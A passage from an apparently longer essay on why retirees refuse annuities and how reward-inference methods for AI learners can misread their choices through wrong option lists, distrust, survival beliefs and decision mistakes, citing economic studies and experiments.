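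Chile instead restricts the alternative to an annuity. Chileans who retire with savings above a certain threshold must use a central electronic platform, where they choose between an annuity and a programmed withdrawal. With a programmed withdrawal, the savings stay in the pension fund, which pays them out on an official schedule. The payments fall over time, and the family inherits whatever remains at death. *Auctioning Annuities* (Aryal, Fajnzylber and colleagues, 2021) reports that close to 60% of these retirees annuitize, and one plausible reason is that they can't simply take a lump sum.

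Suppose retirees everywhere have the same preferences and choose according to the softmax rule, and that out of 100 people offered all three options, 88 would take cash, 7 an annuity and 5 a programmed withdrawal. Without the cash option, people would split between the other two in the same 7-to-5 ratio, so 7 out of 12, or 58%, would choose the annuity. A learner whose model wrongly included cash among Chileans' options would infer that they like annuities far more than Americans do.

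Chile is an imperfect test of this explanation because its market also removes other obstacles. All annuities there are linked to inflation, 13 to 15 insurers usually compete for each customer, the platform lists their offers side by side, and the government guarantees a large part of the pension if an insurer fails.

Chilean retirees' choices offer a useful way to estimate bequest motives. A retiree can pick an annuity with a guaranteed period, during which her family keeps receiving the payments if she dies. A longer guarantee means a smaller pension, and the size of the reduction differs between retirees. Aryal and colleagues used these differences to estimate how much income people would give up for their heirs, and found that more than 40% of those who bought annuities put no value on bequests.

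That figure doesn't apply to all retirees because it leaves out those who chose programmed withdrawal, the natural choice for someone who wants to leave money to heirs. Aryal and colleagues note that a buyer may choose an annuity with no guarantee because she has no heirs, can't afford to leave anything, or is leaving her house. If the data don't include the house, her choice will make her look indifferent to her children. They also assume that insurers know each customer's life expectancy as well as she does, which rules out adverse selection, the tendency of people who expect to live longer to buy annuities. The economists Illanes and Padi have found such selection in Chile and observe that differences in bequest motives partly offset it.

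### Learners with the wrong list of options

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) tested what happens when a learner is wrong about which options a person had. In their introductory example, a shopper notices only the expensive peanuts with flashy packaging and buys them. A robot that assumes she also saw a cheaper, larger pack infers that she likes flashy packaging and higher prices.

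In the experiments, a simulated person crossed a 20-by-20 grid that contained patches of lava. She chose the best route from a list, and a robot inferred from her choice how much she minded lava and delay, but it assumed she had chosen from a different list. Freedman and colleagues then measured regret, which is how much worse the robot's own route was than the one it would have taken if it had known her real list. They tried 24 pairs of lists for each type of error.

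When the person's list and the robot's list both included the best route, average regret was close to zero. It was 0.23 when the robot's list contained every route on hers plus the best route, which she didn't have. An observer makes this kind of error by assuming that a retiree could have bought an annuity that no one offered. Regret was much higher, 2.06 on average and 24.7 at worst, when the robot's list also left out some of the routes she had. In that case, her choice could be the worst on the robot's list, and the robot would infer the opposite of what she wanted.

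The same thing could easily happen with annuities. Suppose a retiree has no access to an annuity and can either keep her savings for later or spend them at once. She keeps them because she is afraid of running out of money. If the data record only whether people bought an annuity or kept their savings, she appears to have chosen the option that gives less protection against outliving her money, and the learner infers that she doesn't care about running out. If the data had also included the option to spend everything, her choice would have counted as some evidence of caution.

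These results come from small artificial worlds and mostly from random lists, and the median regret was zero in every category. But Freedman and colleagues also tried one realistic error, in which the person considered only routes that ended at the goal and so overlooked one that avoided the lava. The robot's regret was 0.67. They suggest that a learner should assume a long list of options, which makes the worst type of error less likely, and check the list with the person.

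A longer list of options would help the learner in the savings example, but it wouldn't remove the error about the annuity. The retiree's behaviour wouldn't reveal that error either. A robot can detect that its list is wrong if the person does something that isn't on it, but keeping one's savings is on every list.

### Forbidden or merely unrewarding

A learner can try to infer which options are unavailable instead of assuming a list of options, which is the aim of inverse constrained reinforcement learning. This is difficult because a large enough penalty in the reward function can produce the same behaviour as a constraint. But *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the two generalize differently. A constraint rules out an action whatever the rewards are, whereas a penalty no longer deters the action once something else outweighs it.

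The two-period fund makes the difference concrete. Joining is worth 0.35 more than staying out, and with σ at 0.1, 97% of retirees join if they can. Suppose that none of them can. A learner that doesn't know this could explain their behaviour with a penalty of 1 for joining, because it would then expect only about one in 700 to join. In a sample of a few hundred people, it would probably never notice the difference. Its predictions go wrong as soon as circumstances change:

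| Change | What happens if joining was impossible | What the penalty predicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody joins | About 0.1% join |
| A bonus for joining that doubles first-period spending | Nobody joins | 60% join |
| The fund opens to everyone | 97% join | About 0.1% join |

The usual way to learn constraints is to assume that the reward is already known. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions* describes a version of this method, and applied to retirees it would work roughly as follows:

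1. Simulate people who pursue the known reward and obey any constraints found so far.
2. Compare the situations they reach with those that real people reach.
3. Train a classifier to pick out the situations that only the simulated people reach.
4. Treat those situations as forbidden, and repeat until the two groups behave alike.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses a variant in which several tasks share one constraint and each has its own known reward. If people avoid the same thing whatever they are trying to achieve, a constraint is the more likely reason.

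With retirees, this method's weak point is its assumption that the reward is known. The giver in the earlier example refuses an annuity because she wants to leave an estate. A learner whose given reward includes only her own spending predicts that she will buy, and when she doesn't, it infers that something prevents her. It mistakes a preference for a constraint, which is the reverse of the mistake ordinary IRL makes.

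Knowing the constraint doesn't fully reveal the reward either. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example with two actions and a rule that the second can be taken at most three quarters of the time. Suppose someone takes it exactly that often. If there were no rule and σ were 1, the softmax formula would imply that she values the second action 1.10 more than the first. With the rule, she may value it 1.10 more or 100 more, since she can't take it more often. Similarly, British annuity purchases before 2015 were uninformative because people who would have bought anyway looked the same as people who bought because they had to.

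Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, train a policy to imitate people while respecting the constraints their behaviour demonstrates. In their experiments, the policy learned to obey several types of constraint together, even when people performed the task in different ways. Such a policy is enough for a machine that has to act within the same limits, but it doesn't show what a retiree would do if those limits were lifted.

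*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) comes closer to what the annuity puzzle requires. It drops the assumptions that everyone has the same reward and that this reward is known in advance. It groups people by their behaviour, fits separate reward weights to each group with maximum-entropy IRL, and infers one set of constraints shared by all groups. The method then treats differences between groups as preferences and can treat whatever everyone avoids as a constraint.

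Retirees face different constraints, however. Some workers' plans offer an annuity and others don't, and a minimum purchase of $25,000 excludes only people with little money to spare. A method that looks for shared constraints could put the workers without an offer into a separate group and infer that they dislike annuities. A record of which plans offered annuities would prevent that mistake.

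## Distrust and mistaken beliefs about survival

A retiree whose plan does offer an annuity may still refuse it because she distrusts the company that sells it. She may fear that the insurer will go bankrupt, or suspect that the price is unfairly high or that the insurer will find an excuse not to pay. Or she may dislike dealing with insurers even if they always pay in full. The fear and the suspicions are beliefs that evidence could change, while the dislike is a preference and belongs in her reward function.

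| Kind of distrust | Where it belongs | What might change her choice |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer may fail | Beliefs | A government guarantee, or evidence about the insurer's finances |
| The terms are unfair | Beliefs | Price comparisons, or records of how reliably the insurer pays |
| She dislikes dealing with insurers | Reward | The same income from another source, such as the government |

The difference matters to a learner that will manage a retiree's money. In the two-period fund, joining raises her utility by 0.35 if the fund is sound, and a belief that it has a 36% chance of failing explains why only 12% join. A dislike of the fund that lowers the utility of joining by 0.55 explains it equally well. Suppose the learner is correctly informed that the fund is safe. Enrolling a retiree who wrongly fears failure would raise her utility by 0.35, but enrolling one who dislikes the fund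 would lower it by 0.20.

Even if the learner is sure she is mistaken, it should show her the evidence rather than just enrol her quietly. If she is enrolled but still expects the fund to fail, she will hold back other savings in case it does, and lose part of the benefit.

### Will the insurer pay?

Briggs, Rogers and Tonetti (2023), in *Risky Insurance*, surveyed about 1,040 Americans over 45 on how reliable they thought annuities were. Respondents placed 20 balls in bins that stood for full payment, no payment and fractions in between. On average, they expected to receive 81.5% of next year's promised payment. They saw a 29% chance that the annuity would become worthless at some point in their lives, and only 11% thought this couldn't happen. Insurers have defaulted far less often than these answers imply.

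The survey also separated what people believe from how much they dislike risk. Respondents chose between their uncertain payments and a smaller, certain payment. On average, they valued the annuity at 73.8% of what it promised. Of the missing 26.2 percentage points, 18.5 reflect the shortfall they expected and 7.7 reflect their aversion to the risk.

People who put the chance of default 10 percentage points higher are about 2 points less likely to own an annuity. If everyone thought there was no risk of default, the fitted relationship predicts that 24% would own one instead of 12%. This may overstate the effect of distrust, because owners answered about the policy they had, while everyone else had to imagine one. Owners may also have come to trust their insurer after years of punctual payments. Even if the prediction is right, about three quarters of people would still not own an annuity.

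We can't tell from the question about default whether respondents feared bankruptcy or distrusted the terms, because it covers both insurers that go out of business and insurers that claim the customer broke a clause. Respondents expected annuities, but not care insurance, to pay less after a fall in the stock market, which hints at an answer. Briggs and colleagues tentatively suggest that people worry about the insurer's finances with annuities and about rejected claims with care insurance.

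In a later version of the paper, Briggs, Rogers and Tonetti (2026) put these beliefs into a model of saving and insurance over a lifetime. In the model, eliminating the risk of nonpayment would substantially raise insurance ownership, reduce median savings by 11% and improve welfare by 1.7%. The modeled people therefore save partly because they distrust insurers, and a learner could mistake that saving for evidence of a bequest motive.

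Economists disagree about how much a small chance of insurer default should matter. *Annuity selection in the presence of insurer default risk and government guarantees* (Searle, Ayton and Clacher, 2024) describes one model in which the best share of wealth to annuitize falls from 75% to 20% if the insurer is rated AA instead of being perfectly safe, and another in which a similar risk makes almost no difference.

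The doubter from the earlier example shows how this can happen. The annuity pays her 1.8 for each unit she puts in if she survives and the insurer is solvent. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that the insurer will fail and pay nothing. With logarithmic utility, she still annuitizes 98% of her savings. If her risk aversion (the γ in Lockwood's formula) is 5 instead of 1, she annuitizes only 44%, because she wants to avoid being left with very little. At that level of risk aversion, she would annuitize 74% if she could recover a quarter of the promised payment after a failure. Searle and colleagues similarly report that a 25% guarantee almost entirely restores demand in the model with the large effect.

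American states have guaranty associations that protect annuity owners when an insurer fails, but most states bar insurers from advertising them. *Optimal annuitization with imperfect information about insolvency risk* finds that people who don't know about these associations may annuitize less, even if they think a highly rated insurer has only a modest risk of failing.

Experiments give mixed results on how much people care about the risk that an insurer will default. Searle and colleagues describe studies of household and theft insurance in which many people refused a policy with any chance of default, or accepted it only at a much lower price. But when people in Hong Kong chose between two annuities and no annuity, the insurer's risk rating mattered much less to them than inflation protection or a guaranteed payment period. People may react much more strongly to default risk when a question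 draws attention to it than when it is one of several features.

Searle and colleagues studied more than 80,000 real choices on Chile's annuity platform, which shows each insurer's offer next to its risk rating. Riskier insurers tend to offer higher pensions. About 24,000 retirees turned down the highest offer for one from a safer company, which cost them about $125 a year each. In 2009, a change in the minimum pension reduced the average share of an annuity that the government would cover after a default by about 3 percentage points. This gave retirees more reason to choose safer insurers, but the proportion who did so hardly changed, except among the richest.

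Searle and colleagues conclude that most retirees don't take default risk into account, but the cut in coverage was too small to show this convincingly. A retiree who put the chance of default at 10% would lose only 0.3% of her expected pension from it, so she would have little reason to switch even if she had thought carefully about the risk. The study also covers only people who bought annuities, so it would miss anyone who distrusted every insurer and chose a programmed withdrawal instead.

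### Unfair terms and dislike of insurers

Hershfield and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Shu and others on why annuities seem unfair. Retirees who have saved for decades feel strongly that the money is theirs, and the thought of losing it by dying early is painful. Together, these feelings make an annuity more likely to seem unfair, however much it might pay back.

That makes unfairness harder to classify than the table suggests. If a retiree thinks the price is too high, a bigger payout should reduce her suspicion. If it doesn't, she may dislike the product, or she may be making the regretter's mistake of counting an early death as a loss. A researcher could find out which by explaining that the money left by buyers who die goes largely to the survivors, and seeing whether she still objects.

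Some suspicion of the price is also justified. *Demand for Annuities* reports an experiment that varied annuity terms and compared people's own survival expectations with estimates tailored to each person. It finds that annuities are objectively not fairly priced. A retiree who believes this is not mistaken, so a learner has no error to correct. The annuity may still be worth buying, as in the two-period example with a 14% load.

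There is less evidence about plain dislike of insurers. In the survey by Briggs and colleagues, self-reported trust did not significantly predict people's beliefs about nonpayment or whether they owned an annuity. But a trusting person can still dislike insurance companies. A better test would offer people income with the same guarantee from an insurer or a public agency, and measure how much more the insurer had to pay for people to choose it.

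### How long people expect to live

A retiree may trust the insurer but expect to die before she gets her money's worth. In *What matters for annuity demand*, Arapakis and Wettstein (2023) compared how long Americans expected to live with life tables that account for sex, race, education and year of birth. People aged 55 to 59 underestimated their remaining life by 1.6 years on average, and people aged 60 to 65 by 1.2 years. In both groups, women were about a year and a half more pessimistic than men.

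As the earlier example showed, pessimism alone doesn't justify refusing an annuity that pays only in the second period, but it can tip the decision for someone who also wants to leave a bequest. It can also tip the decision when an annuity locks up money that the buyer would rather spend soon. Suppose a retiree has 100 and no wish to leave an estate, and she must annuitize everything or nothing. A fair annuity would pay her 66.7 now and 66.7 in the second period if she is alive. If she correctly puts her chance of survival at one half, she accepts. If she puts it at 10%, she refuses, because she would rather spend 90.9 now and keep 9.1 for later. But if she can choose how much to annuitize, she puts in 27.3, which lets her spend the same 90.9 now and twice as much later. Pessimism makes her want a smaller annuity, and she buys nothing only if insurers don't sell one that small.

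*Survival Pessimism and the Demand for Annuities* (O'Dea and Sturrock, 2023) models people who misjudge their own survival while insurers price annuities on the real odds. Arapakis and Wettstein report that pessimism can substantially reduce demand in this model. They found a much smaller effect in data on annuity ownership, using 32,179 survey responses from people aged 55 to 65. An extra year of actual life expectancy, with pessimism unchanged, was associated with a 0.20 percentage point increase in the probability of owning an annuity. One year less pessimism was associated with an increase of only 0.023 points. On these figures, correcting the average person's error would raise ownership by about 0.04 points, compared with the 8.8% of people who ever buy an annuity.

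These figures probably understate the role of beliefs. They imply that among people who expect to live equally long, those with a longer actual life expectancy are still more likely to own an annuity. But people who act on their beliefs can't respond to a life expectancy they don't believe they have, so either the survey measures beliefs poorly, which would make their effect look too small, or people who live longer differ in other ways that lead them to buy annuities. Both estimates are only marginally significant once Arapakis and Wettstein control for health, family and pensions.

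*Health Shocks and Annuity Choices* studies a sharper change in expectations, a first diagnosis of cancer. According to the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College (2026), the study compares 14,945 Swedes who received the diagnosis in the three years before they retired with 15,117 who received it afterwards, on the assumption that the timing was essentially random. The diagnosis reduced the value of a life annuity by 33% but the share of people who took one by only 5.5%. At that rate, underestimating an annuity's value by a tenth would reduce a retiree's likelihood of choosing it by less than 2%. In an accompanying laboratory experiment, people responded less to what they knew about their health because they relied on the default option. Beliefs may therefore matter more where retirees have to make an active choice.

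Information about longevity can increase demand for annuities. Hershfield and colleagues cite research from 2022 and 2023 that found this effect, particularly when the information explained how long a retiree's income would have to last. This suggests that some people know roughly how long they might live but haven't worked out what that means for their savings. If so, the information corrects their planning as well as their beliefs.

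Arapakis and Wettstein find that people are too pessimistic about their survival between 55 and 70 and too optimistic between 70 and 85. A retiree could therefore refuse an annuity at 65 because she expects to die soon, then spend too little at 80 because she expects to live a long time. A learner that assumed her beliefs were accurate would infer a bequest motive from this behavior too.

### Why choices can't reveal both beliefs and rewards

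The very cautious doubter annuitized 44% of her savings when she thought there was a 1% chance of failure. A doubter with logarithmic utility would do the same if she put the chance at 25%. An observer could tell them apart by raising the annuity's payout from 1.8 to 2.5. The doubter with logarithmic utility would then raise her share to 58%, while the very cautious one would lower hers to 41%, because she could get a good income from a smaller purchase.

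Choices reveal only the product of how likely an outcome is and how much it matters, so some combinations of beliefs and rewards lead to the same choices at every price. Suppose insurers tend to fail in recessions, when a retiree's children need help, so money is worth three times as much to her if the insurer fails. She thinks the chance of failure is 10%, so she gives money a weight of 0.9 if the insurer pays and 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 if it fails. Another retiree values money equally in both cases but thinks the chance of failure is 25%, so her weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Both put three times as much weight on the case where the insurer pays, so they buy the same amount at any price.

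The ambiguity is very large in a full decision process. In the earlier model with 900 states and two actions, a learner that must also infer beliefs has to estimate the probability of each possible next state for each of the 1,800 combinations of state and action. This adds more than 1.6 million unknowns without adding any data. Economists usually remove all of these unknowns by assuming rational expectations.

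The tennis study that Rawat and Rust describe instead fixes the reward at 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. The state is the score and the action is the direction of the serve. Suppose a server aims wide 73% of the time on a deciding point and follows the softmax rule with σ equal to 0.1. Then she must believe that a wide serve is 10 percentage points more likely to win than a central one (0.1 × ln(0.73/0.27)). If the two serves in fact win equally often, her belief is wrong. This calculation gives only the difference between the two probabilities, so the economists also had to restrict the form that beliefs could take. They concluded that professionals serve suboptimally because their beliefs are distorted.

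That conclusion depends on the assumption that players care only about winning. If a player avoided some serves because they strained her shoulder, someone using the method would wrongly infer that she misjudged how often those serves win.

A learner can sometimes infer a person's mistaken beliefs by watching her pursue known goals, then use those beliefs to infer her goals in other tasks. Reddy, Dragan and Levine proposed a method of this kind in 2018 for people who misunderstand how a machine responds to its controls.

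For a retiree, the first task could be to choose between two insurers that offer the same type of annuity. Her feelings about her heirs affect both offers in much the same way, so if she accepts a lower pension from the safer company, the learner can infer something about how likely she thinks the other is to fail. It could then use this belief to interpret her choice between an annuity and cash. The method would go wrong if she picked the safer company for another reason, such as a familiar name.

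Rawat and Rust also describe cognitive science research in which researchers model people as planners who may act on false beliefs, and infer those beliefs together with the people's goals. In a Bayesian version, the learner starts with a probability for each combination of belief and reward, and updates it after observing choices. If two combinations predict the same choices, as with the two retirees above, their relative probabilities never change, so which one ends up more probable depends on the starting probabilities.

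### Asking people for their probabilities

The learner can also ask retirees how likely they think the fund is to fail. Economists have increasingly asked people about their beliefs, and Manski surveyed this research in 2004. If 12% of retirees join the two-period fund, the learner can explain this by a bequest reward of 1.09, a suspected 36% chance of failure, or a mixture of the two. Each percentage point of suspected failure reduces the bequest reward needed to explain the choices by about 0.03. If retirees say the chance of failure is 29%, the average that Briggs and colleagues found for annuities, the implied bequest reward falls from 1.09 to 0.22.

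The result depends on how accurately people reported their beliefs. Some very high answers raise the average of 29%. The median answer corresponds to a 0.5% chance of default per year, or about 12% over 25 years, and with that figure the bequest reward would be 0.73. The ball method also can't record small probabilities accurately, because each of the 20 balls stands for 5%. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance of receiving nothing next year has to report either 0% or 5%.

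Beliefs about survival are also hard to measure with survey questions. Hershfield and colleagues note that people's expectations differ depending on whether they are asked about living to a certain age or dying by it. Arapakis and Wettstein had only each person's estimated chances of reaching two ages, so they had to assume a shape for the rest of the survival curve.

Still, the answers contain real information. In the survey by Briggs and colleagues, randomly varying the order of the questions and the size of the policy made no significant difference to the answers. About 84% of respondents ranked the three types of insurance by risk consistently with the probabilities they gave, and people with higher financial literacy expected annuities to pay more of what they promised. A learner should therefore treat a stated probability as a noisy measurement of a belief, and allow for the error when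 it infers the reward. It could also ask separately about bankruptcy and refused payments, since a guarantee against bankruptcy won't reassure a retiree who expects the insurer to dispute her claim.

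## When refusing an annuity is a mistake

A retiree may refuse an annuity she is offered even though she trusts the insurer, knows her chances of survival and doesn't want to leave an estate. Her reward, beliefs and options all favour buying, so the mistake must be in her planner, the process that turns them into a choice.

A mistake here is a choice that serves a person's own aims worse than another option she had, given what she could have known at the time. Unusual aims don't make a choice a mistake, so a woman who lives frugally in order to endow a donkey sanctuary may be choosing well. Going without an annuity that nobody offered isn't a mistake either. Because the definition depends on what she could have known, it also excludes choices that turned out badly through bad luck or because of a reasonable but false belief. What someone could have known is sometimes unclear, though. The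 doubter could perhaps have found out about her state's guaranty association in five minutes, which would make her refusal partly a mistake, but she may not know there is anything to look up, since insurers mostly can't advertise it.

Some mistakes about how much annuity to buy are too small to matter. If very different amounts would leave a retiree almost equally well off, as in the earlier model of health costs, she could sensibly decide not to spend a week working out the best one.

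The definition is hard to apply to real retirees because an outsider doesn't know their aims. Experimenters can avoid this problem by setting an aim themselves and paying people to pursue it.

### A game in which everyone should buy

For *Failures of Contingent Reasoning in Annuitization Decisions* (2023), Luttmer, de Oliveira and Taubinsky paid 3,038 American adults to play a two-stage game. A player starts with 90 tokens and has a 50% chance of surviving to the second stage. She must keep at least 40 tokens for each stage. In either stage, she earns 25 cents for each token from the 41st to the 80th and nothing for any beyond that. She can save tokens for the second stage one for one, or buy an annuity that costs 20 tokens and pays 30 if she survives.

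Without the annuity, the player's best plan is to save 40 tokens and keep 50, which earns $2.50. With it, she pays 20, needs to save only 10 more, and keeps 60, which earns $5.00. The annuity doubles her earnings despite its 25% load. Yet 28.6% of players refused it, even though there were no heirs, the insurer couldn't fail, and the players knew the odds and had passed a test on the rules.

Luttmer and colleagues then varied how the choice looked. The annuity costs 20 tokens except where the table gives another price.

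| How players met the choice | Share who took the annuity |
|---|---|
| An offer to buy the annuity | 71% |
| The same offer at 10 tokens | 88% |
| An offer of insurance against losing income | 66% |
| Two options side by side | 75% |
| Side by side, after players had planned their savings | 81% |
| Only the final tokens in each stage, with no mention of annuities | 87% |

Economists had suspected that people find it strange to insure against something good, such as a long life. The third row counts against that idea, because take-up fell when the same contract protected players against a bad event. It helped players to see how the annuity and the savings fit together. Many apparently noticed the 20 tokens they would spend but overlooked the 30 tokens they would no longer have to save. Luttmer and colleagues call this a failure of contingent reasoning, meaning that people don't work out what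 they would do in each case before they choose.

Random error alone doesn't explain why take-up rose from 75% to 87% when the consequences were spelled out. Spelling them out didn't change any payoffs, so the softmax rule predicts no change in take-up. The rule does better on price. It fits the 71% if σ is about $2.70, and it then predicts 86% at the lower price, close to what happened.

Players with more financial knowledge and a better grasp of the game gained four times as much from the clearer versions as other players did, so financially knowledgeable people make the error too. Luttmer and colleagues think the 13% who refused even in the clearest version had probably stopped paying attention.

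The game shows that people do refuse annuities by mistake, but it is weak evidence of how many retirees do. The stakes were a few dollars, the players were adults of all ages, and most of them bought the annuity. Something other than mistakes must explain much of the gap between 71% in the game and about 12% among Americans with savings, though mistakes may be more common in real decisions, which involve many more contingencies to overlook.

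### The same annuity in different words

The best-known framing experiment comes from *Why Don't People Insure Late-Life Consumption?* (2008), by Brown, Kling and colleagues. In an internet survey, people aged 50 and over read about two fictional men, Mr Red with a life annuity and Mr Gray with a savings account, and judged which had made the better choice.

Some respondents read a version about spending. Mr Red can spend $650 a month for as long as he lives. Mr Gray can choose how much to spend, and his money will last for life if he spends $400 a month but only until he is 85 if he spends $650. Other respondents read a version about investment. Mr Red puts $100,000 into an account that earns $650 a month for life, but he can't withdraw the principal, and the investment is worth nothing when he dies. Mr Gray puts $100,000 into an account that earns 4%, and he can withdraw the money whenever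 he likes. Mr Red's annuity was preferred to Mr Gray's savings account by 72% of those who read the spending version and 21% of those who read the investment version.

Both versions are accurate, but each leaves the reader to work out a different risk. Readers of the investment version have to calculate that Mr Gray could run out of money in his eighties, while readers of the spending version have to notice that Mr Red can't withdraw his capital to fix a leaking roof.

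### Two prices for the same income

A person who knows what an annuity is worth to her should price a small increase in it roughly the same as a small decrease. Brown, Kapteyn and colleagues (2015), in *Cognitive Constraints on Valuing Annuities*, asked 2,112 Americans to make hypothetical trades between a lump sum and $100 a month of Social Security. They used Social Security because people know it lasts for life, it rises with inflation, and no insurer is involved.

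The median respondent wanted $13,750 to give up the $100 a month but would pay only $3,000 to get it. The payments had an expected value of about $16,900. For the typical respondent, the two prices differed by a factor of ten.

A shortage of cash could explain a low buying price, but it didn't account for the answers of 91% of respondents. People also tend to overvalue what they already have. Brown and colleagues checked for this by rewording the choices so that keeping one's present benefits was no longer an option, and the gap hardly changed.

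People who asked a high price to sell also tended to offer a low price to buy. Brown and colleagues suggest that someone who can't tell what an annuity is worth protects herself by trading only on very good terms. In line with this, the gap between the two prices was smaller among people with more education, numerical skill and financial knowledge. A one-standard-deviation increase in an index of all three cut the ratio of the two prices by about 45%.

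This matters for inference because a retiree with savings decides whether to buy an annuity, while a worker whose employer offers to buy out her pension decides whether to sell one. A cautious woman could refuse both offers. A learner would conclude that she dislikes lifetime income if it saw only her refusal to buy, and that she values it highly if it saw only her refusal to sell.

Her caution is not obviously a mistake, either. Brown and colleagues point out that being reluctant to trade things they can't value generally serves people well, since the other side may understand the contract better. A retiree who can't judge an annuity and has nobody impartial to ask may be right to refuse it, even if a better-informed person with the same aims would buy it. More than 6% of respondents made a choice that is much harder to defend. They would not give up $100 a month for $200,000, although interest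 of 0.6% a year on that sum would replace the income and leave the capital untouched.

Ability is not randomly assigned, so its link with the price gap could reflect other differences between people. Brown, Kapteyn and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral Impediments to Valuing Annuities*, varied the difficulty of the problem. They asked 4,060 adults to advise a fictional single, childless 60-year-old man on similar trades. Some read that he would almost certainly die between 75 and 85. Others got a harder version, with either a wider spread of possible lifespans or irrelevant details about how he had qualified for Social Security. The harder versions increased the ratio between the selling and buying prices by 14%.

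Half of the respondents first read a short, neutral story about the risks of spending savings quickly or slowly. This reduced the ratio by about 13%, mostly by raising the price at which people advised buying, but a large gap remained. The story counters narrow bracketing, the habit of judging one decision apart from others that affect it. People were judging the annuity without thinking about how they would otherwise make their savings last, much like the players who forgot that they could save less.

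All these answers were hypothetical, but some real choices are also hard to reconcile with stable aims. Brown and colleagues (2015) cite a study of public employees in Oregon, who were more likely to take a lump sum when the annuity they gave up for it was worth more. Another study found that demand for annuities fell after a good year for shares, as if people expected shares to keep rising.

### Anchors and defaults

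Numbers that have nothing to do with an annuity's worth can also change what people will accept. In the 2015 survey, raising the first lump sum shown on the screen by 10% raised the price people later settled on by 3.7%. The increase was about 9% among the fifth of respondents with the lowest ability scores, and there was no clear effect among the fifth with the highest.

Hurwitz, Sade and Winter (2020), in *Unintended consequences of minimum annuity laws*, tested whether a law can act as an anchor in the same way. They ran a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of students and one of a representative sample. In the surveys, people divided retirement savings between an annuity and a lump sum. One group heard of no law, another heard that a minimum annuity was compulsory, and a third heard that the government had repealed such a law. Hurwitz, in *Using behavioral insights to increase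 annuitization rates*, reports that demand for the annuity was higher in both groups that heard of a law, even though the third group was free to ignore it. But an early version of the study, *Can Mandatory Minimum Annuity Laws Have Unintended Consequences?*, warns that a minimum may also lower demand, depending on how it compares with what people expect to need.

The result makes it harder to use reforms to separate constraints from preferences. If Britain's old rule still affects what seems a normal amount to annuitize, British retirees' choices since 2015 don't yet show what they would have chosen if the rule had never existed. It is also unclear whether following the old rule would be a mistake, since a person who knows little about annuities might reasonably take a legal minimum as a hint from people who know more.

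Defaults raise the same doubt. Brown and colleagues (2019) describe a study of ten Swiss firms in which far more employees took an annuity where it was the default than in the one firm that paid a lump sum by default. Because only one firm had the lump-sum default, differences between workforces could explain part of this gap. In Sweden, where the national pension also pays an annuity by default, researchers found that a nudge changed pensioners' choices. An employee may stick with a default because she takes it for advice, can't face the forms, or never thought about it, and only the last is plainly a failure to plan. Hershfield and colleagues add that annuity defaults can hurt people in poor health, so taking an annuity by default can be a mistake too.

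### Fear of losing the premium

Loss aversion means giving losses more weight than gains of the same size. The regretter has a particular form of it, in which she counts her premium as lost if she dies early. She and the giver made the same choices, but we might be able to tell real people like them apart by their choices between types of annuity.

In *When Loss Aversion Jeopardizes Lifelong Income*, Hallstein, Liebler and Maurer modelled German savers who can buy shares, bonds, plain life annuities and annuities with a refund for the heirs. The refund makes an annuity 15 to 25% more expensive. In the model, savers who want to leave money to heirs still mostly prefer the plain kind, because the refund shrinks with every payment and is worth nothing if the buyer lives long, whereas bonds go to the heirs whenever she dies. But owning bonds doesn't reassure someone who can't bear to lose money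 on the annuity itself. When the researchers added a moderate aversion to such losses, the simulated savers bought a mixture of both kinds, as real customers do. A wish to leave bequests could not produce that mixture by itself.

That is useful evidence that the bequest motive isn't the whole explanation, though it assumes simulated savers who otherwise plan perfectly. Real buyers may choose refunds because an adviser recommended them or because they misjudge what refunds are worth. Hershfield and colleagues cite experiments in which people overvalued a related feature, a guaranteed period of payments.

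In the model, loss aversion is part of what savers want, so those who pay for a refund are choosing correctly. Yet Hallstein and colleagues also describe avoiding the cheaper annuities as costly and hope that clearer explanations will make people worry less about losses. This advice assumes that savers would see this worry as a mistake if they thought it through. Some would, but others might understand the contract perfectly and still spend years dreading an early death that would "waste" their money. For them, the dread is a real drawback of owning an annuity.

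### What regret shows

Hurwitz and Mitchell (2025) found that many older Americans regret not having bought an annuity. Their regret might seem to settle whether refusing was a mistake, since the judgment is their own. Hershfield and colleagues treat it as a sign that low demand for annuities leaves these people worse off.

Regret after a bad outcome doesn't prove that the decision was bad. Suppose 100 of the givers described earlier refuse an annuity that pays 1.8 for each unit, which is the correct choice given their aims. Fifty of them die, and their heirs receive the money as planned. The other fifty live on 33.3 each when they could have had 60. A survey of older people would reach only these survivors, all of whom could truthfully say they wish they had bought the annuity. It would miss the dead, for whom refusing turned out well.

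So even if all the survivors regretted refusing an annuity, refusing might not have been a mistake for any of them. Regret is stronger evidence of a mistake when it concerns the reasoning, as when a woman says she never considered that she might live to 95, or thought that the insurer could stop paying when her premium ran out. It would also help to know how many buyers regret their purchase after a serious diagnosis.

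### From a framing effect to a mistake

To get from the framing effects that Hershfield and colleagues rely on to the claim that refusing annuities is a mistake takes several steps:

1. People choose differently under two descriptions of an annuity.
2. Both descriptions offer the same thing and convey the same information.
3. What a person wants doesn't depend on the description.
4. So at least one description leads some people to choose against their own aims.
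5. The misleading description is the one under which they refuse.
6. Real retirees meet annuities under a similar description.
7. So many real refusals are mistakes.

The evidence for the first step is good. In the 2008 experiment, 72% of respondents preferred the annuity in the spending version and 21% in the investment version, so at least 51% of people would prefer it only in the spending version. The second step is weaker where the frame is a law or a default, because people may take either as advice. It is also questionable for the 2008 experiment, because respondents had to work out different facts in each version.

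If the second and third steps hold, the fourth follows, but the mistake could be in either direction. The 51% may be wrong to refuse the annuity after reading about investments, or wrong to accept it after reading about monthly spending. A self-insurer, who needs cash for a possible care bill, could well make the second mistake, because the spending version makes it easy to forget that Mr Red's money is locked up. Brown and colleagues (2019) believe that framing does impede good decisions, but they still call it "a leap of faith" to infer that a choice is more rational because demand is higher.

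The sixth step needs evidence about the market, where most buyers deal with an adviser or agent whose description of the product nobody records.

### Choosing the frame that counts

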